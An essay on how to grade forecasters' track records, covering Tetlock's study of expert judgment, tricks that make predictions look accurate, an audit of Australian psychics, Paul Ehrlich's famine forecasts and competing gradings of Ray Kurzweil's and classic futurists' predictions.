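# Judging forecasters: track records, calibration and self-interested predictions

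## What makes a forecast possible to judge

Companies, governments and voters rely on forecasters, and most have no way of knowing whether those forecasters are any good. Judging a forecaster means comparing their predictions with what happened, over enough predictions to tell skill from luck. Psychologists, statisticians and weather scientists developed most of the methods for doing this. The methods are hard to apply to predictions about artificial intelligence, because many of those predictions concern events years away and many come from people who gain when others believe them.

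A prediction has to meet some conditions before anyone can grade it. In one invented example, a consultant says on television, "AI is about to gut the legal profession, and the law schools have no idea what's coming." In another, a researcher writes, "I put 70% on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counting fewer paralegals in May 2028 than in May 2026. If the Bureau stops publishing the figure, ignore this forecast."

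Once the 2028 figure comes out, a reader can check the paralegal forecast by looking up two numbers. The consultant sounds more certain, but no outcome by 2028 would force the consultant to admit a mistake. If law firms cut staff, the consultant was right. If firms hire more people and give the contract-reading to software, the consultant can still call that "gutting". If very little changes, the consultant can say the gutting is still "about to" happen.

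A forecast, in the strict sense, is a statement about the future, ideally with a probability and a date, that events can count for or against. The researcher's sentence meets that description. It also has a settling rule, which fixes in advance the event or source that decides whether the prediction came true. The probability matters as much as the date. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner point out in a note to *An Optimistic Skeptic*, the first chapter of *Superforecasting* (2015), that "could" covers anything from a one-in-ten-million chance of an asteroid strike to a 70% chance of an election win, so a pundit who uses it can take credit if the event happens and avoid blame if it doesn't.

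Even a forecast with all these parts may be easy to get right, so the researcher's 70% needs to be compared with a baseline, a simple method that a skilled forecaster should beat. One baseline is the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. A reader could work out what share of the occupations the Bureau counts shrank over a typical two years. If a third did, someone who had never heard of AI would say 33%, and by saying 70% the researcher is claiming to know something more. Other baselines include a trend line and the average guess of a crowd. If paralegal jobs had already been falling for ten years, the trend line would point to a further fall, and the researcher would deserve little credit for predicting one too.

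The consultant and the researcher differ in conduct, and the terms "analyst" and "psychic" describe the difference. An analyst states in advance what would count as being wrong and keeps every prediction on the record. A psychic leaves room to claim success whatever happens. The same person can behave either way from one prediction to the next. *Judging the Prognosticators* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2016) gives the filmmaker Michael Moore as an example, though not in these terms. In July 2016 Moore wrote that Donald Trump was certain to win the presidency. In August, with the Trump campaign in chaos, he wrote that Trump was sabotaging himself so that he could quit before the vote. In October, with Hillary Clinton surging in the polls, he tweeted that the July essay had stirred millions to take the threat seriously. Whoever won, Moore could use one of these statements to claim success. Four years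 earlier he had behaved like an analyst in at least one respect, when he made a prediction that could fail and did, that Mitt Romney would win.

A single outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability forecast was good. Many people said that Nate Silver, whose final forecast gave Clinton roughly a 70% chance, got the 2016 election wrong. But that forecast also gave Trump roughly a 30% chance, and events with a 30% chance happen about three times in ten. Suppose a reader thinks 70% and 50% are equally likely to have been the better number for Clinton. Trump's win had a 30% chance under the first number and a 50% chance under the second, so the reader should now favour the second by 5 to 3. Their confidence in it rises only from 50% to about 63%.

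A single result can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalled that the most overconfident experts had given Clinton a 95% or even 98% chance. A 98% forecast left Trump a 2% chance, one-fifteenth of what Silver gave him. Forecasts in the middle of the range can be judged only in large numbers. Of a hundred separate events that someone rates at 70%, about seventy should happen.

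Even a large number of predictions may not show whether a forecaster is skilled, because a good-looking record has four possible explanations: skill, luck, vague or selectively reported predictions, and deceit. A forecaster can sound confident in all four cases. A coin flip had an even chance of picking Trump, and when so many pundits make so many predictions, a few are bound to be right by luck. A record can also look good because the predictions could hardly fail, or because the forecaster mentions only the ones that came true. A track record therefore has to include all the predictions a person made in a stated period and subject, with their outcomes. A deceitful forecaster says something he or she does not believe, or tampers with the record afterwards.

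### Tetlock's study of expert judgment

Before the 1980s, hardly anyone had collected enough expert predictions to separate these explanations. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), Tetlock's interest began in meetings about Soviet intentions and American policy. Renowned specialists there made authoritative predictions that contradicted one another, and counterarguments did not change their minds. Tetlock gathered forecasts for about twenty years, starting in 1984, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

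Tetlock's participants were 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, among them economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically held doctorates and averaged more than twelve years of experience. They took part anonymously, and Tetlock asked them about regions and subjects inside and outside their fields. He had 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007).

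Each question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert spread ten points across them. Collins gives two examples in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*: whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election, and whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The three-part format probably explains why some accounts give 28,000 predictions instead of 82,361, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,500. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration, which is whether things rated at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and on discrimination, which is whether the expert gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

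The main baseline was chance, which gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third. Tetlock called it the dart-throwing chimpanzee. On average the experts barely beat this baseline, and they frequently did worse. They did slightly worse than a rule that always predicted no change, and much worse than formal statistical models. They did about as well outside their fields as inside them. They also expected too much change, which partly explains why the no-change rule beat them.

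The experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they rated at 90% happened about 70% of the time. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance took place, and about 27% of those they considered certain did not.

These averages combine two groups, which Tetlock named after the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory everywhere, called things certain or impossible, and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however". Foxes drew on many sources, doubted grand theories and were happy to say "maybe". Tetlock and Gardner reported in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the chimp would have beaten the hedgehogs soundly. The foxes beat the chimp and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, though not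 by much. Ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not separate good forecasters from bad ones.

The groups also responded differently to being wrong. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have shifted their view after a failed prediction, given the odds that expert had stated beforehand. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. When a prediction came true, hedgehogs moved 80% of the way and foxes 60%, according to LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*.

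Foxes can see many ways for something to happen, but this can lead them to believe in too many of them. When Tetlock asked experts to judge the chance that Canada would break up by considering many detailed scenarios, their probabilities should have added up to 1 but came to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among foxes.

LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's data, experts' overconfidence correlated positively with their prominence in the media. Tetlock's newspaper column *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?* (2010) discusses this alongside the record of the boldest long-range forecasters. Between 1985 and 2005, the "boomsters" gave an average probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the "doomsters" gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Neither group lost much public attention as a result.

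The World Bank's *(Not) predicting the future* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who went further and wrote that accuracy falls as renown rises. His claim is close to Tetlock's correlation between fame and overconfidence, since overconfidence reduces accuracy. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether producers pick overconfident people or airtime makes people overconfident. Either way, an expert's fame is not evidence of accuracy, and if anything it is slight evidence against it.

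### Objections to the study

The most damaging criticism concerns the choice of questions. Tetlock screened his questions to avoid bothering participants with "dumb questions". The economist Bryan Caplan, a self-described defender of experts, argued on Econlib (2005) that "dumb" could only mean dumb to a specialist, so the screening removed the questions on which specialists agree and are usually right.

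Caplan added on Econlib (2007) that the answer format also made the chimp look better. Someone guessing blindly at next year's GDP growth might say minus forty per cent or a million per cent, but the three options rule out such answers in advance. The chimp therefore benefits from the knowledge of whoever wrote the options. Caplan called the questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps".

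This seems right as far as it goes, and it means that "no better than chance" applies only to disputed questions with sensible answers already laid out. It does not mean that experts know nothing, let alone that other people know more. The only laypeople in the study, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, did worse than both the experts and chance.

Tetlock agrees with much of this. In *Superforecasting* he complains that his finding was garbled in retelling. The average expert did little better than guessing on *many* of the questions, not all of them. Experts beat chance most easily when forecasting one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. Tetlock had reason to complain, since the British politician Michael Gove cited the book during the Brexit campaign to support his claim that the country had had enough of experts.

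Caplan's point is a weaker defense of the experts against the other baselines. The rule of predicting more of the same was tested on the same questions with the same options, and it still did slightly better than the experts. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that at five years hardly anyone does appreciably better than random guessing, and those who do are no better than simple extrapolation.

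Whoever writes the questions can decide the result. Tetlock and Gardner acknowledge this in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, where they say that a researcher can make people look terrible with impossible questions or brilliant with easy ones. Tetlock's answer was to let others choose the questions. For the tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015, the intelligence community supplied about 500 questions of the kind its own analysts face. Most concerned events only months away. Some participants did much better than chance and also beat harder baselines, and Tetlock called the best of them superforecasters.

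A second criticism is that Tetlock asked for the wrong kind of prediction. The economist John Cochrane suggested that hedgehogs are good at conditional forecasts, such as what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy, and that Tetlock had asked mostly for unconditional ones. *Putting political experts to the test* (2010) likewise notes that the study did not try to judge predictions about the effects of policies, which are a large part of what governments want from experts.

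Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that conditional policy forecasts are very hard to grade. Governments rarely enact the exact policy the forecaster had in mind, so the forecaster can always say that the condition never held. They added that they knew of virtually no evidence that experts are better at foreseeing policy shifts than at foreseeing their consequences. Their reply explains why nobody had tested Cochrane's idea but, as they acknowledged, does not show that he was wrong.

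Others accept the result but dispute its importance. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argued that it should have surprised nobody, because expertise is an accumulation of facts about a subject and gives no special ability to turn them into predictions. Tetlock's own view is similar. He told Knowledge at Wharton that experts are very good at asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but often act as if they were also good at forecasting.

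The hedgehogs have defenders too. Tschoegl, who spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, saw that clients wanted the range of possible outcomes as well as a best guess. Tschoegl and Armstrong's rule of thumb for getting both is to talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then take the average and the spread. Tetlock's data lend this some support. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' wild errors pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out. But the average hedgehog forecast beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs, so a person who listens to just one will usually do worse than a person who averages several.

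The hedgehogs in the study defended their failed predictions by saying they had nearly come true, had been the right mistake to make, or would come true later. Few of them made the same allowance for rivals who had been wrong. Many also remembered giving higher odds to what happened than they actually had. Tetlock had the original numbers, so he could score everyone again, allowing for these defences. The foxes stayed ahead when he gave extra credit for hard questions and for bold predictions that came true, and only implausibly generous credit for near misses closed the gap.

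## How predictions can look right without skill

Unlike Tetlock, most audiences have only the forecaster's own account of what he or she predicted, and at least seven things can make that account look better than it should. Professional psychics provide clear examples of most of them. Richard Saunders, in *The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project* (2021), collected more than 3,800 predictions that 207 Australian psychics and astrologers had published in magazines and newspapers, on television and online.

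### Counting only the hits

The simplest method is to make many predictions and talk only about the ones that come true. According to the investment site Stockopedia, the illusionist James Randi, known for exposing fake psychics, wrote "I James Randi will die today" every morning, signed and dated the note, and put it in his pocket. Someone who did this for fifty years until they died would write about 18,000 notes, and the public would hear only about the last one, which would be the only one that was right.

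In 2001 the psychic Kerry Kulkens published a prediction that terrorists would target major American cities, with a lot of carnage. After September 11 this looked remarkable, and Saunders marked it as correct. But Saunders's collection contains 213 predictions by Kulkens, and fewer than 5% came true. Even if each of the 213 had independently had only a 1% chance of coming true, Kulkens would have had about an 88% chance of getting at least one right. Readers need the full list of predictions to see this.

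In the stockbroker letter scam, a broker hides wrong predictions by no longer writing to the people who received them. The broker first writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. If it rises, the broker writes again only to the 512 people who got the correct prediction, telling half to expect a rise and half a fall. After five weeks, 32 people have seen five correct predictions in a row. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten, and the broker asks that person for money.

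Whatever the market did, the broker was certain to end up with one person who had received ten correct predictions in a row. Someone guessing would have only one chance in 1,024 of doing this, which would be good evidence of skill if the broker had written to nobody else. But over the ten weeks the broker sent 2,046 letters, and exactly half were wrong. The recipient couldn't discover this from their own ten letters. They would have to see what the broker sent to everyone else, or insist on predictions that the broker publishes to everybody before the event.

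The same thing can happen without fraud if journalists pick out the one commentator in a thousand who has had a superb run of predictions. To judge that run, a reader needs to know how many commentators there were to begin with.

### Predictions that can hardly fail

Vague predictions are hard to count as misses. In 2009 the psychic Sarina Damen predicted that a "major Hollywood couple, with connections to Europe" would separate. It is unclear which couples are major or what counts as a connection, so no outcome could prove her wrong, and several could seem to confirm the prediction.

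Shortly after the September 11 attacks, the Australian magazine *New Idea* printed a verse about two brothers "torn apart by Chaos" and a burning city. The magazine credited the verse to Nostradamus and dated it 1654, 88 years after his death. According to Saunders, a Canadian student called Neil Marshall had made up the verse to illustrate how easily people can fit a vague prediction to events.

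The economist Alfred Cowles had the same trouble with stock market forecasts. Stockopedia quotes his complaint from the 1940s that forecasters could often argue afterwards for a different interpretation from the reader's. Cowles avoided this by converting each forecast into an investment. He treated a completely optimistic forecast as advice to put all one's money into shares, then worked out what someone following the advice would have earned. Someone following the forecasts would have done worse than the market. For other vague predictions, the equivalent is to ask the forecaster beforehand what would count as a miss.

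Some predictions are clear but nearly certain to come true. One psychic in Saunders's collection foresaw the death of a well-known American comedian. Another foresaw large earthquakes in several places, including California and Japan. A third, Donna Abraham, was negative about the Western Bulldogs' chances of winning the 2011 Australian football premiership. There were 17 teams, so anyone who said the same about each of them would have been right 16 times. Even a complete and honest list of such predictions will show a high hit rate. Only a baseline can show that the hits took little skill, so Saunders's team compared predictions with past trends and put the obvious ones in a separate category.

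A prediction without a date also can't fail, because it could always come true later. Whatley and Agar (2025) cite a 2022 report by the Future Today Institute, a consulting firm, that predicted synthetic biology would make aging "a treatable pathology" but gave no date. When they asked about the firm's earlier publications, a spokesperson said it no longer kept its past reports available.

A forecaster can move a predicted date. Whatley and Agar note that Elon Musk's target for missions to Mars went from 2022 to 2024, then 2026, then 2028. Someone grading these dates should treat each as a separate forecast, so that the first two remain misses whatever happens in 2028. Gardner (2011), in *Future Babble*, describes a longer series of forecasts by the economist Ravi Batra, whose bestseller *The Great Depression of 1990* came out in 1987. When the American economy went into recession in 1990,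 Batra looked prophetic. The recession was short and mild, but Batra spent the rest of the decade writing that a depression was imminent, a forecast that, if repeated constantly, will look prophetic at the start of every recession.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

A forecaster can also wait for the event and then decide what the prediction meant. In the first edition of a book about Nostradamus, John Hogue identified the prophesied Antichrist as Ayatollah Khomeini. After Khomeini died, Hogue changed it to Saddam Hussein in the next edition.

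In 2020 an Australian television psychic known as Harry T claimed to have predicted COVID-19 in an email to producers four years earlier. Viewers saw four points from the email, including that China was taking over America and that more people were getting sick, "almost like the flu". They did not see the whole email, so they could not tell what else he had predicted. Saunders would have graded one of the four points wrong, one too vague and two so likely that they were no evidence of skill.

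Forecasters who grade their own predictions can make a poor record look good. In 2006 Kerry Kulkens and her daughter Sarah had a web page listing 176 of their predictions, with ticks beside the roughly 75% they thought had come true. They had ticked a prediction that people would use antigravity to lift heavy objects, which had not happened. The remedy is for someone else to do the grading, using the wording as first published and a settling rule that nobody can change afterwards.

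Finally, a forecaster whose predicted disaster does not happen can claim that the warning prevented it, which can make a failed prediction look better than a correct one. Sometimes the claim is true. If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse and the city repairs it, the bridge's survival does not count against the engineer. Other forecasters who use this defence should likewise be able to point to something people did because of the warning, and show that it was enough to change the outcome. The defence also requires that the original forecast allowed for prevention, so it does not help someone who said the bridge would collapse whatever the city did.

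### What the audit of psychics found

Saunders's collection covers the years 2000 to 2020 and took twelve years to compile. The team kept a copy of each original source so that nobody could alter the wording later, and split long predictions into parts. One paragraph about the actress Cate Blanchett became four predictions, with verdicts that included correct, wrong and unknown. From June 2020, a group of five to ten people met online every week for over a year to research the outcomes, and Saunders settled disagreements. To see how well people without claimed powers would do, he and seven volunteers published 162 predictions of their own for 2017.

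| Verdict | Psychics, 2000–2020 | Volunteers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 53% | 61.1% |
| Too vague | 19% | 1.2% |
| Expected | 15% | 10.5% |
| Correct | 11% | 27.2% |
| Unknown | 2% | 0% |

Counting the vague and expected predictions as successes would raise the psychics' hit rate from the 11% that Saunders gave them to 45%. Among the predictions that Saunders marked correct or wrong, the psychics got about 17% right and the volunteers about 31%.

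The British magazine that reprinted the report gave it a headline claiming that psychics did worse than random chance. The figures can't support that because, unlike with Tetlock's three-option questions, nobody knows how often a guesser would be right about Nicole Kidman's love life. Australian Skeptics' *Psychic project full results released* says the psychics were "probably a lot worse" than other people. The only possible basis for that comparison is the volunteers' 162 predictions, but the volunteers chose what to predict and may have chosen easier things. Saunders himself treats their result as a talking point.

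The graders may also have been biased against the psychics, since Australian Skeptics ran the project and many of the disputed predictions ended up as "too vague". But such bias is unlikely to have hidden real psychic ability, because Saunders found that unlikely predictions almost never came true. The psychics also missed most of the 210 major events he listed, ten from each year.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

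Some of the same techniques appear in the record of Paul Ehrlich, a distinguished Stanford biologist. He became famous for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which sold millions of copies. In it he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Over the next few years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Unrealized Horrors of Population Explosion* (2015), he forecast that 65 million of the dead would be Americans and that the planet would lose its capacity to support humanity within 15 years.

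Most of these predictions had dates and could be proved wrong, so at this stage Ehrlich was behaving more like an analyst than a psychic. They turned out to be wrong. Gardner reports in *Future Babble* that between 1961 and 2000 the world's population doubled while the calories consumed per person rose by 24%. In India, which Ehrlich had considered hopeless, they rose by 20%.

Paul Ehrlich's best-known miss is weaker evidence against him than it seems. In a 1971 speech he said that if he were a gambler he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* reports that he called this "likely", which is stronger than what he said. If a rival had put the chance at 1%, England's survival would favour the rival by only about 2 to 1, because Ehrlich gave survival a 50% chance and the rival gave it 99%. The case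 against Ehrlich rests on his series of misses, though these count for less than the same number of unrelated errors because most followed from one belief, that food production could not keep up with population.

Gardner (2010), in *Beware The Overconfident Expert*, shows how Ehrlich moved the date of India's predicted collapse. When food shortages returned in 1973 and 1974, Ehrlich published *The End of Affluence*. He wrote that India might, with luck, last until the end of the century, but that the events leading to its dissolution had already begun. In 1975 India declined all foreign food aid.

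Gardner's main complaint, according to a Wikipedia summary that Luu quotes in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, is that Ehrlich rarely acknowledged the predicted famines that didn't happen but was happy to take credit for predicting AIDS and global warming. Ehrlich had predicted disease caused by overcrowding or by starvation weakening people's immune systems, and Gardner thinks it a stretch to call that a forecast of AIDS. Global warming was one of several scenarios that Ehrlich had described, and Gardner objects to his claiming that one while disowning the others. Ehrlich deserves some credit for raising global warming so early, but only if his failed famine predictions are counted too.

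Ehrlich admitted that he would have lost the bet about England, but added that the English were "having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else". This replaced his prediction with one that could not fail. In a 2015 interview reported by the Pulitzer Center, he said that timetables for disaster mean something "very, very different" to people in his field. He also said that he would not repeat everything he had written, but that he had meant to raise awareness and had succeeded. He and his wife Anne had already argued in *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) that the original book's basic message had become more important since 1968.

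The point about timetables might excuse a famine that came ten years late, but it does not explain why people had more food per person for decades. Stewart Brand, the founding editor of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and a former ally, asked how many years have to pass without the world ending before someone concludes that the reasoning was wrong.

Raising awareness is a better defence, because a warning can be useful even if its forecast is wrong. But Ehrlich also used the forecast to recommend a policy. He endorsed a proposal by the writers William and Paul Paddock that rich countries should stop sending food to countries they considered doomed, with India first on the list. That policy makes sense only if the famine is close to certain. Monkombu Swaminathan, the scientist who brought the new high-yield crops to India, told Gardner that cutting off aid "would have been a terrible tragedy".

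Ehrlich also has little claim to have helped prevent the famine by raising the alarm. He had written that no crash program would work, and India's wheat harvest jumped from 12 to 17 million tons in 1968, the year his book came out, which is too early for the book to have been the cause. According to the Pulitzer Center article, fears about population may have helped in a general way, but those fears had been growing since the 1950s.

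Ehrlich's reputation among scientists survived all this. In 1994 the United Nations Environment Program awarded him and Swaminathan a joint prize. He died in March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). That December, in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objected to a tribute in a leading scientific journal that called him a "visionary".

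### Why the record does not prove intent

People can use most of these techniques without meaning to deceive. Some make hundreds of predictions because that is their job, and remember the hits because other people congratulate them on those. Experts who are unsure often speak vaguely. A doctor may tell a patient something nearly certain because the patient needs to hear it. An engineer may move a date because the work took longer than anyone expected, which is fine as long as the old date stays on the record. Reinterpretation can also be sincere, since many of Tetlock's experts misremembered the odds they had given. The stockbroker letter is different because one person has to write both versions, so anyone who saw the whole mailing could be fairly sure of fraud.

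A track record doesn't show whether a forecaster believed the predictions, and Saunders accepts that nobody may ever know whether the psychics in his collection think they have a gift. Evidence of belief usually has to come from elsewhere, and in Ehrlich's case there is a little. In 1980 he accepted a ten-year bet on resource scarcity with the economist Julian Simon, one of his main critics, and when he lost he sent Simon a check for $576.07. If Ehrlich had privately thought his forecasts were nonsense, he would have had little reason to agree to a public test with a deadline, although the sum was small compared with the attention the forecasts brought him.

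Luu quotes a summary of Gardner's criticism that calls Ehrlich's scorekeeping intellectually dishonest or evasive, but also attributes it to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when facts contradict a belief they are committed to. The second explanation would mean that Ehrlich was mainly fooling himself. His wrong predictions don't settle which explanation is right, because people on the other side made similar ones. Herman Kahn, a founder of the Hudson Institute and a determined critic of Ehrlich, wrote in 1967 that the Soviet Union would probably have one of the world's fastest-growing economies in 2000.

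## Turning public statements into a graded record

Several people have graded the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor best known for predicting that a computer will pass as human by 2029, and their results range from 94% to 7% correct. Kurzweil produced the two highest figures himself. He gave the first to a blogger in January 2010, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), and published the second that October in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, recruited volunteers to grade the same predictions, and seven years later he repeated the exercise with a later set. Luu's 2022 review of futurists gave the lowest figure.

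Most of this gap comes from decisions the graders made about what to count and how to read it. A careful grader makes those decisions in a fixed order, much as Saunders did with the psychics:

1. Choose the source texts and the period before looking at any outcomes.
2. Extract every prediction in those texts, including the dull and embarrassing ones.
3. Split compound predictions into parts that can be true or false separately, and note which parts depend on one another.
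4. Remove statements that could not have turned out false.
5. Give each prediction a date and a settling rule, keeping to the forecaster's own wording.
6. Translate words like "likely" into probabilities, using a table written in advance.
7. Ask several people to grade each prediction without seeing one another's verdicts.
8. Publish the whole list, with reasons, including the cases on which the graders disagreed.

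None of the Kurzweil gradings followed all eight steps.

| Grader | Predictions | Number | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | For 2009, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | The same | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | The same | 172 | 42% |
| A second volunteer group, 2013 | The same | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | For 2019, from the same book | 105 | 12% "true", 52% "false" |
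| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list, for dates up to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

### What goes on the list

Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7% describe different sets of predictions, though people often compare them as if they described the same one. The 86% covers 147 predictions for 2009. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the figure in an article that cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu graded that list. About fifteen of its entries concern 2009, and about forty concern 2019. Writing about Zitron in 2026, Luu mistakenly described the 7% as Kurzweil's score on the exact predictions behind the 86%.

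The mistake matters because the 2019 predictions were worse. Armstrong's volunteers marked more than half of them flatly false, so a list of mostly 2019 predictions would get a low score from almost any grader. Wikipedia's editors also chose which predictions to list, and Luu points out that they left out a failed one about life expectancy and a successful one that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000.

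Graders of the same book can disagree about how many predictions it contains. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 when he reviewed his book in January 2010 and 147 that October, while Armstrong counted 172. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Splitting the sentence this way gives Kurzweil one correct prediction out of two, although the only surprising part was wrong.

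Refusing to split a compound prediction can be just as unfair. One of Kurzweil's predictions on Luu's list is that by 2019 "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use". Luu marked it wrong because the "and" requires both halves to be true, and genetic algorithms, which search for solutions by imitating natural selection, never became that important. But neural networks did, and few people expected that in 1999. A grader who split the entry would have recorded a miss for genetic algorithms and a hit for neural networks, one of Kurzweil's best.

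Splitting a statement into separate predictions also inflates errors when the predictions depend on one another. If three predictions about virtual-reality glasses all assume a fourth, that people will wear the glasses, one mistake counts as four misses. The simplest solution is to split the statement, mark the dependent predictions, and report the score both with them counted separately and with them counted as one.

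Some sentences should come off the list. Luu, for example, did not score the many places where the physicist Michio Kaku wrote that something "may" happen. Easy predictions should stay on the list, with a note that they were easy. Of the 105 statements about 2019, the one Armstrong's volunteers rated truest was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Luu found that Kurzweil's few correct predictions on the Wikipedia list were mostly easy ones, such as that there would be no global economic collapse. They provide little evidence about his theory that information technology improves at an accelerating rate, which is why people listen to him.

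### Reading the wording

Kurzweil's 86% combines 115 predictions that he considered entirely correct with 12 that he called "essentially correct", which mostly meant that they would come true within a year or two. Without those 12, his score falls to 78%. Lateness therefore explains only a small part of the gap between his 86% and the volunteers' 42%, which includes statements they called only "weakly true". Most of the gap comes from how he interpreted his own predictions.

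Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing evidence that included a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this essentially correct after counting the computer and printer on a person's desk, and he argued that a processor with several cores would soon count as several computers.

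Kurzweil had some reasonable complaints about his critics. One of them had discussed only eight of the 147 predictions and called five of those eight false. Kurzweil was also right that a smartphone is, for practical purposes, a personal computer. But he read his predictions loosely or literally depending on which reading favored him. For example, he had predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. When a critic called this false, he replied that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common.

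The science journalist John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, suggested a check on loose readings. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie pointed out that if this meant only that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it had already happened, because such devices were on sale when Kurzweil spoke. A grader can apply the same test to any prediction and refuse to count a hit based on a reading that was already true when the prediction was made.

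Predictions that come true late are harder to grade. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine must pass as human in conversation. Kurzweil argues that if this happened in 2033, Kapor would win the money but Kurzweil's view of the future would have been more accurate. He has a point, since a forecaster who is off by four years has done better than one who expected it to take centuries. A grader can record both facts by marking the prediction as a miss on its stated date and then noting when it came true. Kurzweil's method hides the lateness, because a reader who sees "86%" can't tell which predictions were late.

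### Who does the grading

Other futurists who grade themselves also do well. The blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy* reports that its writer reviewed forecasts for 2025 made in the 1990s and found 66% correct and 22% "essentially correct". Luu mentions another futurist who claimed five out of ten for predictions that commenters on the technology forum Hacker News gave one out of ten at most. Self-grading is not always generous, though. Luu gave the programmer Steve Yegge four and a half out of nine for predictions made in 2004, and Yegge said people had been too kind.

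Independent graders also disagree. Armstrong first graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 himself and found five at least partly true. His nine volunteers then put the share at 42%, and a separate group on the volunteering website Youtopia put it at 30%. Both groups were judging Kurzweil's words against the same facts, so the twelve-point gap gives a rough sense of how uncertain any single grader's percentage is, including Luu's.

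Luu counted 506 ratings of 172 statements in the 2009 exercise, or only about three each. In the 2019 exercise, 34 people made 3,078 ratings of 105 statements, or about 29 each, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. Twenty-four of them graded every statement.

The headline result of that exercise was that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu correctly objects that 12% is the share of all *ratings* that were "true". Luu averaged the ratings of each statement instead, and only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true", or about 3%. But the volunteers filled in 86% of all possible ratings, so the 12% is still a fair estimate of the share of statements a typical volunteer would call true.

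Averaging also distorts the 3%, because it pulls scores towards the middle of the scale. A statement rounds to "true" only if nearly everyone gave it the top mark. Likewise, only 32 statements, or about 30%, rounded to "false", although 52% of the ratings were "false". Luu's method could therefore equally well support the argument that Kurzweil was wrong less often than people think. Publishing the spread of verdicts on each statement avoids the problem, and Armstrong did publish his data. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about simulated environments or images, and rated all five "false".

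### Were the old futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky, former co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. People often object that nobody can see that far ahead. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he tested that objection against the graded predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three", not for the accuracy of their predictions.

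Karnofsky commissioned a small firm, Arb Research, to do the grading. Arb collected about a third of the three authors' nonfiction but none of their fiction. It extracted hundreds of predictions and marked each one right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". It also rated how far each prediction departed from what people expected at the time. Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Karnofsky then looked at the predictions with a time horizon of at least 30 years.

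| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 23 | 129 | 19 |
| Wrong | 29 | 148 | 41 |
| Ambiguous or near miss | 14 | 48 | 7 |
| Hit rate, leaving out the ambiguous | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate, counting them as misses | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Hit rate on difficult predictions, leaving out the ambiguous | 48% | 58% | 6% |

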